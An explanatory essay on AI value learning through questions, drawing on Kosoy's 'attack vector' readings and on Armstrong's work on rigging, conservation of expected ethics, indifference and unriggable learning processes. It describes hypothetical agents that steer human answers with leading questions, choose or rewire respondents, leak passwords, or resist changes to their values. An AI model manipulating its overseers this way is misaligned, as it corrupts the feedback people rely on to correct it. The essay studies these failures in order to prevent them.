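# How an AI that learns values by asking questions can steer the answers it gets

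## Learning what people want by asking them

In value learning, an AI system works out what it should aim for from people's answers, choices or feedback, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote in. In one version, the AI asks a user questions through a dedicated interface, called the question channel, and treats the replies as evidence about what the user wants. But the AI picks the questions, and the way it asks them can change the answers.

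Value learning grew out of dissatisfaction with writing goals down. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts and receives scores, the goal is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. (A utility function does the same for a whole course of events, usually by adding up rewards over time.) Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher who ran a lab at Berkeley, recalls in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that the field used to pretend that a perfect reward function "falls from the sky". Researchers then moved to learning the function from human feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made this a research programme with two parts. The system learns a reward function from the user's feedback, and a separate stage of training teaches it to maximise that reward.

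Much of what people care about has no precise definition, which is the main reason to learn it. Most people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to state the rule they use, and "a good holiday" is much harder to define. Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of learning agents, makes a similar point about people's knowledge of their surroundings in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019). She prefers a procedure with a human in the loop to translating that knowledge by hand into a formal specification, because human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive. The argument seems to apply almost as well to values.

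Researchers who try to recover reward functions from behaviour alone keep finding that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. For any behaviour, one can even construct a reward function that gives the maximum reward for doing exactly what the person did. Kosoy reports in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded from such reasoning that behaviour by itself essentially cannot reveal what somebody values. She disagrees, and hopes to rule out such contrived functions by penalising complexity. Asking questions doesn't fully solve the problem, since an answer is also behaviour, but it lets the AI pick a case that would distinguish between the candidate reward functions, which might never come up in years of watching.

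### From a question to an action

Take an assistant that books a user's weekly trip to another city. It can choose a night bus, which is cheap, or a fast train, which isn't. The assistant entertains two hypotheses. In general a hypothesis is one candidate account of how the world, the user and the user's values work; these two differ only about the values. If the user cares mostly about money, the bus scores 10 and the train 4. If the user cares mostly about time, the bus scores 2 and the train 9. (The numbers are invented.)

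Before it has any evidence, the assistant gives the money hypothesis a probability of 60% and the time hypothesis 40%. These probabilities are its prior. Based on the prior alone, the bus has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and the train 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0, so the assistant books the bus.

The assistant can instead ask first whether the user would pay 80 dollars more to arrive three hours earlier. To learn anything from the reply, it needs an assumption about how replies depend on values. Suppose a user who cares about time has a 90% chance of answering yes, and a user who cares about money has a 20% chance. The user says yes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies each prior probability by the chance of that reply, which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for time and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for money. The probability that the user cares about time is now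 0.36 / 0.48, or 75%. The train's expected score rises to 7.75, the bus's falls to 4, and the assistant books the train. The following week the loop starts again with a prior of 75% instead of 40%.

The assistant can also work out in advance whether asking is worthwhile. It gives a yes probability 0.48 and a no probability 0.52. After a yes, its best booking scores 7.75, and after a no, the bus scores about 9.4. The average is 8.6, compared with 6.8 for booking without asking, so asking adds 1.8 points, minus any penalty for bothering the user. This incentive is fine, because the gain comes from fitting the booking to the person.

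The 90% and the 20% apply only to a neutral question put to a user under no pressure. Suppose the assistant had instead asked, "You don't want to waste half your night on a bus, do you?" Many users would say yes whatever they cared about, so a yes would be very little evidence of their values. An answer is invalid if it comes from manipulation or tampering and so carries no information about the user's values. An assistant that applies the 90% and the 20% to an invalid answer will still jump to 75%. Kosoy uses the word corruption for any process that manipulates the user or damages the AI's ability to get reliable information from the user.

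Learning theorists measure how well a loop like this works by its regret, the gap between what the learner achieves and what it would have achieved had it known the truth from the start. If the user in fact cares about time, every bus booking scores 2 where the train would have scored 9, a loss of 7. An assistant that never asks loses 7 every week, or 364 over a year. One that books a single bus, asks, and switches for good loses 7 in total. Kosoy defines regret for an agent that earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor γ just below 1. The utility of a history of states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ is

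$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n R(x_n)$$

and the regret is the expected utility of the best possible policy (a rule for choosing actions) minus the expected utility of the policy the agent actually follows. As γ approaches 1, the agent looks further and further ahead, and one early mistake counts for less and less. A regret bound is a proof that regret stays below some ceiling, ideally one that shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1. Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* gives the informal version: the learner won't make too many mistakes in total. It may take a long time to learn about a situation that rarely comes up, but until the situation does come up, not knowing about it costs nothing.

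### Three readings of "attack vector"

In short forum posts in 2019, Kosoy sketched a design in which an AI questions its user in a formal language, and she remarked that questions can serve as an attack vector. In computer security, an attack vector is a route by which an intruder gets into a system. In a follow-up post, she offered three interpretations of the term for the case where the system under attack is an AI that learns values, and she called them mostly different ways of looking at the same thing. They are informal definitions, and she proved nothing about them in the post, but each emphasizes a different aspect of the problem.

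**Perverse incentives.** In this case the attacker is the AI itself. The booking assistant might predict that a long, tedious questionnaire at eleven at night will end with the user typing "honestly, anything is fine". If its learning rule counts every answer as valid, it will then conclude that any booking would satisfy the user, which gives it a reward function that is very easy to score well on. The calculation that valued an honest question at 1.8 points may therefore value this questionnaire more highly. This can happen without any hostility towards the user, as long as the assistant predicts replies accurately and its rule treats them all as valid. Kosoy also considers questions that exploit a flaw in the system's software or hardware, in which case the recorded answer might not depend on the user at all. She proposes changing the AI's prior so that the AI knows that some answers are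 invalid. This removes the incentive, provided that the AI has some way of telling valid answers from invalid ones.

Her later work, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, addresses the same worry. It outlines a design in which the AI would infer values only from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them. Her stated reason is that this leaves "no perverse incentive to modify the user".

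**Malicious hypotheses.** A serious design would need a prior that covers far more than two guesses about train tickets. The theoretical extreme is the Solomonoff prior, which includes every computable account of what the agent might observe and gives more weight to accounts with shorter descriptions. Some of those accounts contain agents. In a simulation hypothesis, the AI's observations come from a simulation, and whoever runs it decides what the AI sees next. If those operators have goals, the hypothesis behaves like an agent with goals. It predicts well, and so gains probability, until a false prediction would serve the operators' goals. Kosoy calls this a malicious hypothesis and credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with a well-known version of the argument. She adds that simulators have more reason to simulate influential agents, so an influential agent will give such hypotheses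 more credence than an obscure one would. If she is right, the problem gets worse as the AI becomes more powerful.

A malicious hypothesis can exploit the AI's ability to ask questions. Suppose the hypothesis has predicted the user's replies accurately for months and gained a good deal of probability. It then predicts that one oddly specific question will be harmless and extremely informative. The AI asks it, and the question manipulates the user in a direction that suits the hypothesis. Here the AI is wrong about what its question will do, whereas the assistant with the tedious questionnaire predicted that correctly and went wrong in how it counted the answer. The AI could make this mistake even if it gained nothing from easy answers. Kosoy's defence is to let the AI take only actions it is sufficiently confident are safe, so a correct hypothesis in the prior that marks the question as unsafe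 is enough to stop the AI from asking it.

This interpretation is the most speculative of the three because it depends on what a very broad prior contains and how closely a practical system would resemble a learner with such a prior.

**Obstacles to a proof.** In Kosoy's remaining interpretation, an attack vector is something that prevents a designer from proving a regret bound under sufficiently realistic assumptions. The difficulty comes from traps, states from which the lost value can never be recovered. A wasted night on a bus is not a trap, because the assistant can book the train next week. Kosoy gives a minimal example of a trap. An agent earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a second state and earns 0 forever. In a second environment, *a* and *b* swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can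 find out only by acting, and whichever action it takes first traps it in one of the two. No learning algorithm therefore has low regret in both.

Learning theory mostly avoids this problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of the theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm. Some work assumes that the agent's actions don't affect what it faces later, some that no action has irreversible effects, and some that the world resets after every episode. Kosoy points out that the last assumption can hide a lot, since algorithms built for sufficiently general environments that reset tend to enter every trap they encounter eventually, because they explore partly at random. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes what an agent should do when there might be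 traps as a big open question.

A question can also be a trap if it leaves a user permanently convinced of something false, or breaks the software that records replies, because no later question could repair the damage. A theorist who leaves the question channel unprotected can therefore prove a regret bound only by assuming that questions never do irreversible damage. That assumption is hard to believe of an AI that is good at predicting how people respond.

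Seen this way, the problem doesn't require an attacker, because a clumsy question asked in good faith would block the proof just as surely as a manipulative one if it permanently upset the user. This view also sets a fairly strict standard for a defence, which must let the theorist prove the bound without assuming that questions are harmless. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy compares proofs of this kind to those in cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Such proofs reduce the problem to whether their assumptions hold, but they don't provide certainty.

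Her remark that the three are mostly the same thing is clearest in the defences. She thinks the confidence threshold is usually a way to get the effect of the altered prior with less computation. Proving a regret bound without assuming that questions are harmless would require a defence of one of these two kinds.

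## Why a learner that believes every answer prefers some answers

Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked out this incentive with a toy problem in *Cake, or death!*, a 2012 forum post named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and it gives each possibility 50%. One candidate utility function scores a point per cake, the other a point per death. The agent can make one cake or cause three deaths. Before it does either, it can ask its programmer which is better without lowering its score. Deaths are the easier goal to score well on, and the gruesome example makes it clear that a high score isn't the same as the right outcome.

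The agent picks its action with a formula from Daniel Dewey, who wrote on how an AI could load its values from outside:

$$\arg\max_{a\in A}\ \sum_{w\in W} p(w\mid e,a)\sum_{u\in U} u(w)\,p(C(u)\mid w)$$

Here *a* is an action and *e* is the evidence so far. A world *w* is an account of everything that happens, including what the programmer says and what the agent then makes. Each *u* is a candidate utility function, and *C(u)* is the statement that *u* is correct. The agent scores each world by every candidate, weights each score by the probability that the candidate is correct in that world, and averages over the worlds it might end up in.

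Dewey left open whether "correct" should mean true or just believed by humans. His example was an AI that completely trusts its programmers, so it believes every answer they give. In a world where they have said that cake is better than death, that AI gives the cake function a probability of 1.

### What an honest question is worth

The agent can predict what it will do in each of the three possible worlds. If it gets an answer, it will do what the programmer said. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because at even odds they score 1.5 and a cake scores only 0.5.

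| World | What the agent makes | Score, naive formula | Score, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1: it asks and hears "cake" | one cake | 0.5 | 1 |
| w2: it asks and hears "death" | three deaths | 1.5 | 3 |
| w3: it doesn't ask | three deaths | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The naive formula replaces p(C(u)|w) with p(C(u)|e,a), the probability that *u* is correct given only the current evidence and the action. That probability is 50% in every row, since the agent doesn't yet know what the programmer will say. If it asks, w1 and w2 are equally likely, so asking scores (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. Not asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

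The naive formula is mistaken because it judges the agent's later actions by the agent's current values. In w1 the agent will be sure that cake is right, but the formula still counts that cake as half a point. An agent built this way tends to resist any change to its values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warns that this mistake is easy to make without noticing, and found the two versions of the formula mixed together in published work, including Dewey's.

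The corrected formula uses the probabilities that hold inside each world. It gives asking a score of (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which is higher than 1.5, so the agent asks. The booking assistant had the same healthy incentive to ask an honest question.

But suppose the agent already knows the programmer will say "cake". Then w2 is impossible and asking scores 1. Not asking still scores 1.5, because in w3 the agent has heard no answer and its values remain at 50–50. So it doesn't ask and causes three deaths, even though it knows the programmer would have said "cake".

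A commenter on the 2012 post suggested that the problem comes from how a world is defined. If a world also specified what would happen under each choice the agent could make, then "the programmer would say cake if asked" would already be true in w3, and the agent could value cake without asking. This seems to work if there is only one question. Once the agent can choose between wordings, a world might contain both "would say cake if asked plainly" and "would say death if asked cleverly", and somebody has to decide which counts.

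### A leading question scores higher

Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that the reply to a given question will be "death". If the agent believes every reply, the question is worth

$$3q + 1\,(1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

The honest question has *q* = 0.5 and scores 2. The question with the foreseen answer "cake" has *q* = 0 and scores 1. A leading question that always returns "death" has *q* = 1 and scores 3, so the agent prefers it to the honest question and to silence. Even wording that only moves *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.2 points, and the agent would accept any penalty smaller than that to use it.

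The leading question doesn't change what the agent makes. It causes three deaths if it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths if it asks the leading question. The only difference is a sentence from the programmer that the agent arranged to hear, and this doubles the score from 1.5 to 3. (A prior that gave the sentence no weight would leave the score at 1.5.)

Armstrong calls this behaviour motivated value selection. The agent's current values partly determine its future ones, through its influence on whoever teaches it. The agent steers towards the values it can satisfy more easily. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would scheme to have someone confirm "cake", and would give up some utility to get that confirmation. It would look well behaved to an observer, because people want cake anyway.

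I don't think the rigging agent is irrational, and neither did some early readers. One commenter on Dewey's formula pointed out that the inner sum depends only on the world, so it is a single utility function written in complicated notation. An agent that maximises it is consistent. Its fixed goal is "cakes if the programmer says cake, deaths if the programmer says death", and getting the programmer to say "death" is a good way to pursue that goal.

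Armstrong's 2020 post *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* describes a respectable goal with the same structure. A medical AI knows that an operation would help a patient but may operate only with the patient's consent, so it tries to persuade the patient. Whether that is fine depends on what counts as acceptable persuasion and genuine consent, which the formula doesn't specify.

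### Choosing whom to ask

The agent can get the same result without asking a misleading question. In a later version of the problem, there are 100 people called Happy Harry, who all answer "cake", and one called Gory Gertrude, who answers "death". The agent chooses whom to ask. With the payoffs above, asking any Harry is worth 1 point and asking Gertrude is worth 3, so it asks Gertrude. She answers a plain question sincerely, so a ban on leading questions would not prevent this.

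Making the agent pick a respondent at random would help at first. The chance of picking Gertrude would be 1 in 101, so the value of asking would fall to about 1.02. But in this version the agent also incubates the next generation of 1,000 people before it asks, and it can choose any mixture of Harrys and Gertrudes. If it makes them all Gertrudes, a random respondent says "death" 91% of the time, and asking is worth about 2.8.

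Armstrong lists other methods that an agent with a good model of its respondents might use. It could ask when people are tired, or when they are particularly alert. It could use a word in a slightly different sense from theirs. It could pick its hypothetical cases carefully. People tend to react differently to pulling a lever that diverts a train into one person than to pushing one person in front of it, although the cases are formally quite similar. If the agent has to generalise from a few simple cases, it can choose the ones that generalise in the direction it prefers. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten a respondent, or take over the channel and supply the answers itself.

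*Learning and manipulating learning* (2020) gives an extreme example of this last option. An AI writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, whichever is easier to maximise, and then takes what it wrote as the truth. This still fits the abstract description of a procedure that starts out uncertain and updates on an observation.

A learner can also give away the answer when it asks the question. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a 2018 post, describes a bot that runs a forum and earns a reward for admitting users who have the right to see the forum's secret sections. It checks by asking for a password. This check works as long as the bot can send only one fixed message, a request for the password. If it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling every user the password, asking for it, and letting them all in. The post treats this as a form of wireheading (a system's tampering with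 its own source of reward) that value learners are especially prone to.

A commenter saw the example as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. Knowing the password was always a poor stand-in for having the owner's permission, but it was usable until the bot could hand out passwords. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) cites the case to show that a small change in the environment can make a learning process manipulable. The paper calls a process riggable if the learner's actions can shift its expected conclusion.

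### A rule against predictable changes

Armstrong's proposed remedy uses a rule from probability theory. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that the probability a reasoner expects to have, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal the probability they had before seeing it. Its example of a violation is a witch trial in which fleeing proved the accused woman's guilt, but so did staying, because the devil had supposedly kept her from fleeing. If one of these observations raises the probability of guilt, the other has to lower it.

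The booking assistant's honest question follows this rule. A yes raises the assistant's probability that the user cares about time from 40% to 75%, and a no lowers it to about 8%. Weighted by how likely each reply is, the two results average to the original 40%. The assistant expects to learn something, but it can't predict whether its estimate will rise or fall.

Armstrong asks for the same property in values. For every candidate *u* and every action *a*, including the action of not asking,

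$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u))$$

He first called this conservation of expected correctness, and in the 2015 paper he called it conservation of expected ethics. The agent may still move from 50% to certainty, but no action available to it may move it in a direction it can predict. So if it knows that the programmer will say "cake", it must already value cake. It then ends up with one cake and one point whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

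The leading question is a harder case. If the agent believes every reply, its expected probability that deaths are right is 50% under the honest question and 100% under the leading one. No single prior can equal both numbers, so changing the prior can't make this agent obey the rule. The designer has to change how the agent updates on replies or remove one of the questions. The same is true for Harry and Gertrude.

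Some readers were puzzled that a Bayesian agent could break the rule, since Bayesian updating guarantees conservation of expected evidence. Armstrong replied in *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified* with the example of a child who wants a cookie. The child is fairly sure its parents would say no, so it takes the cookie without asking. This is rational if the child scores leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having heard a no at 1, and taking it after a no at −1.

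The guarantee covers only facts that don't depend on what the agent decides. An agent can't shift its own expected estimate of how many pulsars the galaxy had last year, but one powerful enough to build pulsars could shift its estimate for next year. The child's morality is like next year's pulsar count, because it depends on whether the child asks. The rule therefore also requires the agent to treat what is right as independent of its own choices.

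Commenters questioned the example of the child. One thought it was really about penalties, since parents punish a child less for taking a cookie without asking than for taking one after a refusal. Another noted that under many systems of authority, disobeying an order is a wrong in itself, apart from what the order was about. If so, asking does change what is right, and a rule that assumes independence would get these cases wrong. Armstrong granted that the example was imperfect.

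Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a more technical objection in 2020. He argued that if there is a true but unknown reward function, and an agent optimally maximises its expected reward under a fixed prior over the candidates, the agent can't rig its learning relative to that prior. In the discussion under *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong agreed, provided the prior concerns things truly beyond the AI's influence. But he worried that "50–50 on cake and death, then update on what the programmer says" looks like such a prior and is entirely riggable.

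Shah hadn't claimed that every prior would be safe, and Armstrong added a note saying he had misread Shah. Together they seem to have traced the problem to how an agent infers a person's values from what the person says. An agent can apply probability theory flawlessly and still rely on a bad assumption about that inference.

### Statements that mix values and facts

The rule turned out to be too weak. Armstrong changes the set-up so that the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option. It will find out before it acts. For now it expects to make three of whichever is easy, and since each has a 50% chance of being the right thing to make, it expects 1.5 points.

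If a reliable source tells the agent that the moral option is the hard one, the agent will make one of that option once it learns which is hard, so its expected score falls to 1. It therefore has a reason to avoid the source. If it expected to hear that the moral option is the easy one, it would have a strong reason to ask. Either statement leaves its probability for cake at 50%, because cake is as likely to be hard as death is. The agent therefore has an incentive to control what it hears even though the conservation rule holds exactly.

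His repair is to require conservation given any fact *h*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big] = P(C(u)\mid h)$$

Suppose *h* is "death is easy". The agent knows that if it listens, it will conclude that death is wrong in that case. Under the new rule, it must draw that conclusion even if it doesn't listen, so it will make the hard option anyway.

Some readers of Armstrong's forum posts were not persuaded that mixed statements pose a separate problem. One asked him to imagine an AI that knows an action is worth either 0.1 or 1, with equal probability, and then hears from a trusted person that it is worth 0.1. The reader asked whether the AI should wish it had killed that person first. Bad news lowers an agent's expectations, but an ordinary agent gains nothing by not hearing it. Armstrong agreed about ordinary agents, but replied that an agent whose values depend on what people tell it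 can gain by avoiding bad news unless a designer explicitly prevents this.

The same reader then argued that the mixing was a distraction. If a trusted programmer can change what the AI values, the AI can gain by persuading the programmer to value something easy, whether or not facts are involved. I think the reader is right about the source of the incentive, which is the same one behind the leading question. The mixed example is still a useful counterexample because it shows that an agent can pass the simpler test and remain manipulative.

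A broader objection was that any practical system would infer that something is probably bad if people would probably say it is, without needing to hear them say it. Such a system would model preferences as the cause of what people say, and would recognise that what they say under pressure doesn't reflect their preferences. Armstrong thought this required a definition of speaking without pressure or manipulation, which nobody had. Another commenter doubted that a model could detect pressure on a human mind and still be as rudimentary as the objection assumed.

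Armstrong's 2016 *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, which thanks the researcher Jessica Taylor, gives another example against the simpler rule. One robot rewires people to answer at random, and another predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If "cake" and "death" are equally likely beforehand, both robots leave the average probability of each answer at 50%. Both also score 2 points, the same as an honest question, so the agent has no reason to prefer honesty. The conditional rule excludes both robots if *h* can be a fact such as "left alone, the programmer would have said cake". Given that fact, an honest question leads to certainty about cake, whereas random rewiring leaves it at 50%.

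Armstrong says the conditional rule and the corrected formula together seem sufficient, but he doesn't prove this, and he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the rule. He also suspects the rule may be too strong to be useful unless the designer restricts which facts count.

### An agent that doesn't care which answer it gets

The 2015 paper proves a result about a different design. That design grew out of Armstrong's earlier work on off switches, where he wanted an AI to have no reason to guard its switch, without giving it the false belief that nobody would ever press it. He adjusted the AI's utilities so that it scored equally well whether or not the shutdown signal got through. In the 2015 design, the signal is an instruction to change values.

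Suppose the agent currently maximises *u* and receives a signal to switch to *v*. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a minute chance of blocking it for good. Write u→v for the switch and u→u for the block. On switching, the agent's overall score becomes

$$U = v - \mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v) + \mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u) + \text{earlier constants}$$

The agent loses the score it expects under its new values and gains the score it would have expected under the old ones. Both amounts are fixed by the time it acts on *v*, so they don't affect what it does next.

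In the original cake-or-death problem, the agent's starting mixture of values is worth 1.5. If the agent hears "cake", its score becomes cakes − 1 + 1.5, so it bakes one cake and ends with 1.5. If it hears "death", its score becomes deaths − 3 + 1.5, which also comes to 1.5 after three deaths. The agent therefore expects 1.5 whether it asks the honest question, asks the leading question, stays silent or talks to Gertrude.

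Under Armstrong's theorem, this agent acts purely on *u* before the switch and purely on *v* afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires that the agent can't produce unlimited utility, and it rests on three lemmas. The agent is indifferent between possible new values if it loses no utility under *u* by steering towards one or the other. It is indifferent to actions that affect only how well it will later do on *v*. And it goes on maximising *u* as though it would always have *u*. Armstrong also wrote that Paul Christiano had convinced him that indifference deals with the mixed statements, though he was still unsure in what order the agent should process information about both values and facts.

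The guarantee has odd consequences. Suppose a booking assistant values cheap trips today and knows that it will value fast ones tomorrow. If the bus fare will be lower tomorrow, it waits, because an assistant with unchanging values would wait. The next day it no longer cares about the fare, so it never buys the ticket. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, a drawback of indifference that Armstrong accepts. He also notes that the agent might let the mechanism for updating its values decay, or build other agents that lack it.

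The theorem also gives the agent no reason to ask an honest question. Every question is worth 1.5 points, so if the leading question takes slightly less effort to ask, the agent will ask that one. A designer can add a reward for learning, and Armstrong thinks it would be possible to estimate its effects precisely, but the reward destroys the balance the constants were meant to maintain.

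## When the learner's own actions decide what it learns

A more useful learner than the indifferent agent would seek honest answers because it needs them, and would gain nothing by steering them. In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues worked out which learning rules have that property. They considered a learner with only one life, which has to work out its reward function while pursuing it, so human feedback becomes one more thing for it to optimise.

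The running example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker scores 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor scores 1 if medicine is, so banking is the easier goal to score well on. The child can ask its mother or its father. Either parent gives a definite answer, which the child then treats as final.

### Three definitions

Write $h_n = a_1o_1a_2o_2\ldots a_no_n$ for a complete history, which lists everything the learner did (the actions *a*) and everything it saw in return (the observations *o*) over *n* steps. A learning process, written ρ, gives every candidate reward function *R* a probability in the light of such a history:

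$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

The child's life has one step, in which it asks either its mother or its father and hears "banker" or "doctor". The four possible histories are MB, MD, FB and FD, where the first letter is the parent and the second is the answer. The child's ρ assigns probability 1 to the banker function after MB or FB, and to the doctor function after MD or FD.

This definition is very loose. It doesn't require the conclusion to be about anything outside the learner, so even the AI that wrote "cake" or "death" on the ground has a learning process.

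The stricter definitions need three more symbols. An environment μ fully describes how the world responds to the learner's actions. The child considers four environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is what the mother would answer and the second is what the father would answer. The learner's prior over environments is ξ, and its policy is π.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if there is some rule η that ties reward functions directly to environments, so that for every history

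$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$$

The last factor is the probability that the learner is in environment μ, given what it has seen, and it represents ordinary factual learning. The factor before it is the probability that *R* is the right reward function in that environment. The learner's actions don't appear in that factor, so the learner can discover which reward function is right but can't change which one it is.

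The weaker property concerns only averages. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the candidate reward functions at the end of a history, each weighted by its probability. A learner that ends up 50–50 between banker and doctor has the average ½R_B + ½R_D. As Armstrong explains in *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020), it should then behave exactly as if this mixture were its only goal, provided it expects no further evidence about which candidate is right. A process is **unriggable** if the sum

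$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

comes out the same for every policy π, from every partial history $h_m$. The sum runs over all the ways the history could end, and weights the average reward function at each ending by how likely the policy makes that ending. If the learner can change the sum by acting differently, the process is **riggable**. Unriggability is Armstrong's earlier conservation rule, carried over from probabilities to whole reward functions.

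Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If η exists, the learner's expected conclusion doesn't depend on its policy, because that conclusion is the average of what η assigns to each environment, weighted by how likely the learner currently thinks that environment is.

### The same rule under three priors

The child always believes whichever parent it asks. Its beliefs about its parents before it asks determine which of the definitions this rule meets.

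| The child's prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB or DD, half each | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| All four, a quarter each | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| BD for certain | 100% | 0% | riggable |

If the parents are sure to agree, η is easy to define, since it assigns banker in BB and doctor in DD. The child can learn which of the two worlds it lives in by asking either parent.

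If all four environments are equally likely, the averages still match, but no η fits. If the mother says "banker", the remaining environments are BB and BD, and the child is certain about banking, so η would have to assign banking to BD with certainty. If the father says "doctor", the remaining environments are BD and DD, and the child is certain about medicine, so η would have to assign medicine to BD with certainty. No η can meet both requirements. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career for the child to discover, and the answer is determined by which parent it chooses to ask.

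In the last row, the child already knows both answers, so it learns nothing by asking and picks its career by choosing whom to ask.

A designer therefore can't tell whether a rule is a proper learning process just by reading it, because that also depends on the learner's beliefs. How careful the rule sounds is also a poor guide. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI meets the two guards of the old riddle, one of whom always lies. One design immediately asks a random guard and takes the answer as true. Another first establishes which guard is honest and then believes only that one. Only the first design is a proper learning process. While the second AI is still investigating, it can work out what the honest guard is likely to say, and if it doesn't like the answer, it can stop before it is certain which guard is honest or get control of the guard first.

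The careless AI may well end up with the liar's answer. An uninfluenceable process can be wrong about what people want. The definition only guarantees that the learner can't choose the direction of the error.

### Choosing what is worse under every candidate

Suppose the child is certain of BD, and asking the mother now costs 1 point whichever career is right.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
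|---|---|---|
| Score if banking is right | 9 | 10 |
| Score if medicine is right | 0 | 1 |
| What the child concludes | banking | medicine |
| Score by the child's own count | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is one point better under either reward function. The child asks the mother anyway, because it scores itself by the function it ends up with, which gives it 9 if it asks the mother and 1 if it asks the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the learner takes a course of action that does worse than some alternative under every reward function it might end up with.

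Rohin Shah gave a more troubling example in a discussion under Armstrong's earlier post *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. An agent can give someone heroin or first ask whether they would like to try it. If it gives the heroin, it sees their ecstasy and concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking is worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and it concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by 2 points under either conclusion, but the agent scores each action by the conclusion that action would lead to, so it gives the heroin, because 5 is more than 1. Shah found it strange that the agent knows in advance how each action will change its mind.

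An unriggable learner that acts optimally never makes this kind of choice. If plan A is certain to beat plan B under every candidate, A also beats B on any mixture of candidates. An unriggable learner expects the same average mixture whichever plan it follows, so it won't choose B.

A riggable process does not always lead to a sacrifice. The child without the penalty is riggable but sacrifices nothing, because neither parent is harder to ask than the other. The theorem is that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy a sacrifice. After a relabelling, the process still draws the same conclusions from each history, but each conclusion has a new reward function, and any mixture of the old reward functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones.

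The proof constructs one. For the child who is certain of BD, "banking" becomes a function that gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and "medicine" becomes one that gives −1 and 0. Asking the father scores 1 more under both functions. But the child concludes "banking" if it asks the mother, and scores 1, whereas it concludes "medicine" if it asks the father, and scores 0. It therefore asks the mother.

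Whether a given riggable system will harm itself in this way depends on which goals happen to be easy and what it gives up by steering, so the theorem alone doesn't predict it. A designer who doesn't yet know the right reward function can't count on a combination that avoids the harm. Shah, summarising the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), gave the more familiar example of a student who should start a project today whatever the deadline is, but spends today getting the teacher to name a later one.

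### Unriggable learners can still reverse their goals

Unriggability rules out steering the average, but an agent can do a lot of damage without changing it. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss determines its side and its reward function. On heads, it plays white and its reward function gives a reward of 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its reward function gives 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides.

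The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for white winning whether or not it makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because it is much easier to lose a game of chess on purpose than to win one. The swap violates Armstrong's stricter conservation rule, which has to hold given any fact, because given that the coin lands heads, the swap takes the chance of "white should win" from 100% to 0%.

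Ryan Carey, another researcher on agents' incentives, suggested a comparison with medical trials in a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. An unriggable process would be like a treatment with zero average effect, and an uninfluenceable one like a treatment with zero effect on each individual. A pill that raises half of all patients' blood pressure and lowers the other half's by the same amount would be like a process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. Carey offered this comparison as a guess, but it fits the chess example well.

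Shah's student can exploit the same gap. She could get the teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late deadlines for hard ones, without changing the overall mix of early and late deadlines. Shah thought this would satisfy unriggability and probably uninfluenceability, depending on how one formalises it.

#### When the two properties coincide

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial equivalence. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for what the learner will observe and the same average reward function after every history, so the two have the same optimal behaviour. A designer who has checked that a process is unriggable can therefore always find some set of facts that the learner could be said to be learning about.

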